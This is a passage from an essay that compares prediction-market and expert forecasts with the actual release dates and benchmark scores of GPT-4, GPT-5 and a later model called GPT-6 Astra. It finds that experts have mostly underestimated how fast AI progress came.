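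The forecasts also don't fit together well. One commenter on Chris_Leong's post pointed out that Metaculus users expected about three and a half years between the easier system and a superintelligence, even though the medians for the easier and harder systems were further apart than that. The questions use different criteria, and the median of a gap need not equal the gap between two medians, but the mismatch is large. In a parallel discussion, also titled *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), Vasco Grilo answered doubts about the platform by noting that Epoch AI had given Metaculus a weight of 0.23 among the judgement-based forecasts in its review of AI timelines. That weight is sensible, given that the Metaculus date moved 20 years earlier after GPT-3 and then moved most of the way back.

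In a December 2024 copy of the easier Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the median was December 2026, eleven months later than it had been just after GPT-4's release. Over those roughly 20 months, forecasters may have become slightly more pessimistic, or they may only have ruled out dates that had passed without such a system.

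## The same measurement on later releases

GPT-4 was early or late, and large or small, depending on the forecast, but this might be a quirk of a single secretive launch. OpenAI announced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and by then far more people had predicted its release date than had predicted GPT-4's.

### GPT-5's release date

The day after GPT-4 came out, the Metaculus user H559 (2023) posted the question *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* Eventually 1,229 people answered it, nearly ten times as many as answered the last question on GPT-4's release date.

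The oldest forecast comes from a conditional version, Metaculus' *When will GPT5 be announced?* (2023), which stopped taking forecasts on 31 December 2023. The condition was whether an attempted deepfake would make major news that year, which should hardly affect OpenAI's schedule. The lower and upper quartiles were 18 May 2024 and 10 February 2025, so GPT-5 arrived almost six months after the upper quartile. The table compares this forecast with a copy of the main question saved on 12 March 2025, the July prices in Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model*, and the final Metaculus forecast.

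| Baseline | Recorded by | Median | Signed surprise (days) | Outcome percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional version | 31 December 2023 | 25 August 2024 | −347 | about 85 |
| Main question | 12 March 2025 | 5 July 2025 | −33 | about 60 |
| Manifold prices | July 2025 | about 16 August 2025 | +9 | about 34 |
| Main question, final | 7 August 2025 | 14 August 2025 | +7 | about 38 |

As with GPT-4, the release came later than the old forecasts predicted and earlier than the last ones predicted. The final forecast again leans towards "early" because a quarter of its probability was on days before 30 July, which had already passed.

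This time, though, the passage of time explains only part of the drift. Removing every date up to 12 March 2025 from the 2023 curve moves its median to about the end of October. The Metaculus forecasters' median was 5 July, nearly four months sooner, so they had evidently learned something about OpenAI's plans in the meantime. They were also roughly right. The release came 33 days after their median, at the 60th percentile of their forecast, which is too small a miss to need explaining.

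### A small step or a large one

Expectations for GPT-5 were high, and Altman had said it would be a lot smarter than GPT-4. On launch day, Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*, asked whether it would be enough to keep OpenAI ahead. Many users were unhappy, partly because OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, an older favourite, from ChatGPT at the same time, though it restored the model for paying subscribers within days. Marcus, a critic of language models, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming".

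The critics have a good case on the numbers. Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5 scores 150.0, about three points above the best models already available. OpenAI's o3, released less than four months earlier, scores 147.1, and Grok 4, released a month earlier by Elon Musk's company xAI, scores 146.9. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, GPT-5 scored 10% and Grok 4 scored 16%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*.

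The step in March 2023 had been much bigger. The oldest version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on Epoch's list, from June 2023, scores 113.0 and GPT-4 scores 126.2, so a ChatGPT user who switched gained about 13 points at once, with no OpenAI release in between. Before GPT-5, OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and each made GPT-5 less surprising. A user who moved straight from GPT-4o to GPT-5 gained over 20 points, and one who moved straight from GPT-4 gained nearly 24.

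The case that GPT-5 was on trend uses these longer comparisons. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. The first increase amounts to 5.2 doublings in 34 months, or one every 6.5 months. The second amounts to 4.6 doublings in 29 months, or one every 6.2 months. By this measure, GPT-5 was slightly ahead of the earlier pace.

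Epoch also compared gains on individual benchmarks, but this comparison is weaker. It chose well-known tests that the earlier model in each pair had struggled with, which almost guarantees a large improvement, and it calls its own method naive. It had little choice, because recent models already scored too high on the old tests to leave room for large gains. On MMLU, where GPT-4's 86.4% had been newsworthy, o3 already scored 93%.

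So GPT-5 disappointed people who compared it with o3, though it was an ordinary advance over GPT-4. The critics were right that the launch itself added little, but that doesn't show that progress had slowed, because most of two years' progress had already reached the public.

### GPT-4 against a trend drawn afterwards

The same index now allows a comparison that was unavailable in 2023, between GPT-4's time in first place and that of later models. GPT-4 led for about a year, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that no model since has led for as long. The next longest lead was o1's, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since then, with a median time in first place of about seven weeks, and calls GPT-4 "a genuine outlier at launch".

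How far out was it? According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Claude 3 Opus, from the AI company Anthropic, ended GPT-4's lead on 29 February 2024 with 126.5. Suppose that this was where steady progress would have put the best model by then. Going back 352 days at 8 points a year gives

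126.5 − 8 × 352/365 ≈ 118.8

for the day of GPT-4's release. GPT-4 was therefore about 7.4 points above the line, or eleven months ahead of it. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the jump could have been as small as 2 points or as large as 11.

It is also unclear when OpenAI's lead ended. Claude 3 Opus is only 0.3 points ahead, with an interval several points wide on either side. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 121.9, four points less than the March version. Even that score would have kept OpenAI ahead of every other company on the list until Claude 3 Opus, since the best rival before then, Claude Instant, scores 121.1. The list could still be missing a strong competitor, because Epoch AI scores only models with at least four benchmark results. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023, isn't on it.

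This is decent evidence that GPT-4 was a jump above the trend line, but not evidence about what anyone expected. Nobody in 2022 forecast a score of 118.8 for March 2023, so there is no forecast distribution from which to calculate a percentile for the outcome. The line also depends on GPT-4 and later models, and Epoch warns that its estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. GPT-4's score has also changed, from 125.8 in one edition of the index to 126.2 in another.

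The length of a lead also depends as much on the competition as on the leader. If a rival had released something like Claude 3 Opus in the summer of 2023, GPT-4 would now look much less exceptional, though it would have been just as good. On the other hand, GPT-4 looks more exceptional when dated from the end of its training in August 2022, which puts it about 12 points above the line.

People can also foresee a jump above the trend. The Metaculus forecasters who expected an MMLU record of about 83% were counting on a release like GPT-4, so they had already anticipated a good part of the gap between GPT-4's score and the trend.

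### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. People had recorded forecasts of both its release date and the abilities of the year's best model, though the early date forecasts came from very small crowds. In autumn 2025, the page for Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) showed a median of 9 March 2027 for GPT-6, from 16 people. Copies of H559's page from the same autumn show medians of 6 May and 27 May 2027, from 15 and 17 people. Astra came six to nine months before these medians, and before the lower quartile of all three forecasts.

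By April 2026, Polymarket's traders gave a 69% to 74% chance of a public release by 30 September, according to Orrery, a site that republishes prediction market prices. If the chance of release was the same each day, those prices imply an even chance by mid to late July, which makes Astra about six weeks late and the outcome percentile about 64. GPT-6 was therefore early by the old forecast and late by the newer one, the reverse of GPT-5, because these traders had brought their dates forward too far.

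For ability, the best match is Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* In April, its traders' median forecast for the end of the year was about 174. Epoch scored Astra at 167 in September. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, 174 in December corresponds to between 169 and 170 in early September, so Astra was 2 or 3 points below the traders' implied score. A line rising at that pace from GPT-5's 150 reaches 165 by then, which puts Astra 2 points above trend. Both gaps are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The market stays open until 31 December, and the best score on Epoch's list has since reached 173.

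Astra also did not have a lead like GPT-4's. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests, scored Astra 6 points higher on its general index than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, but level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

So Astra easily beat the first forecasts of its release date and roughly matched the forecast of its ability. It is harder to say whether it beat the hype, which seems to have included no figure as definite as 100 trillion parameters. The nearest substitute is the predictions AI company heads had made for the field as a whole. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a range of forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months and found that these executives were mostly slightly too optimistic, while nearly everyone else had expected too little. What the executives promised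 in six months took between six and 18.

### Expert panels in 2026

Todd's verdict agrees with larger surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament. Its newer panel answers questions every month. In late 2025 the institute asked the panel to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

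One reader objected that the test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five correct answers. Earlier models had solved one problem each, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. The objection is fair, because a model that could really solve 14% of such problems would still get five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty, and when many models take the test, it is more likely that one will score well by chance. But the forecast was for the best score on record, whether or not chance contributed, and experts had not expected this score until 2030. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, presumably on a different set of problems.

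The next example depends on more questions. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest METR time horizon by the end of the year, on the stricter version that requires a model to succeed 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The record had passed the public's December forecast before the survey closed, and another 10% would take it past the experts'.

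Some groups have forecast better than this. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of whom heard about the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Signed surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
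| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 62% | 82% | +20 |

Two of these forecasts were almost exact and one was too high. Epoch judged the crowd "mostly right" when the OSWorld result stood at 66.3%, but a later correction doubled the forecast's error on that benchmark. The same forecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

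In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast AI progress about as well as those who expected them later. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's own staff, who did well overall, did worst on questions where they had predicted too much. Following the field closely probably matters more than expecting fast progress. Todd says his own forecasts were low partly because, in early 2025, he doubted whether the previous year's faster pace would last. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also forgot that benchmark scores do not rise in a straight line. A gain from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, and this is nearly true on the log-odds scale too.

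Even very good forecasters have kept making this mistake. Ajeya Cotra, who came third out of the 421, published new predictions for the year in mid-January 2026. Within weeks, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software engineering predictions already felt "much too conservative".
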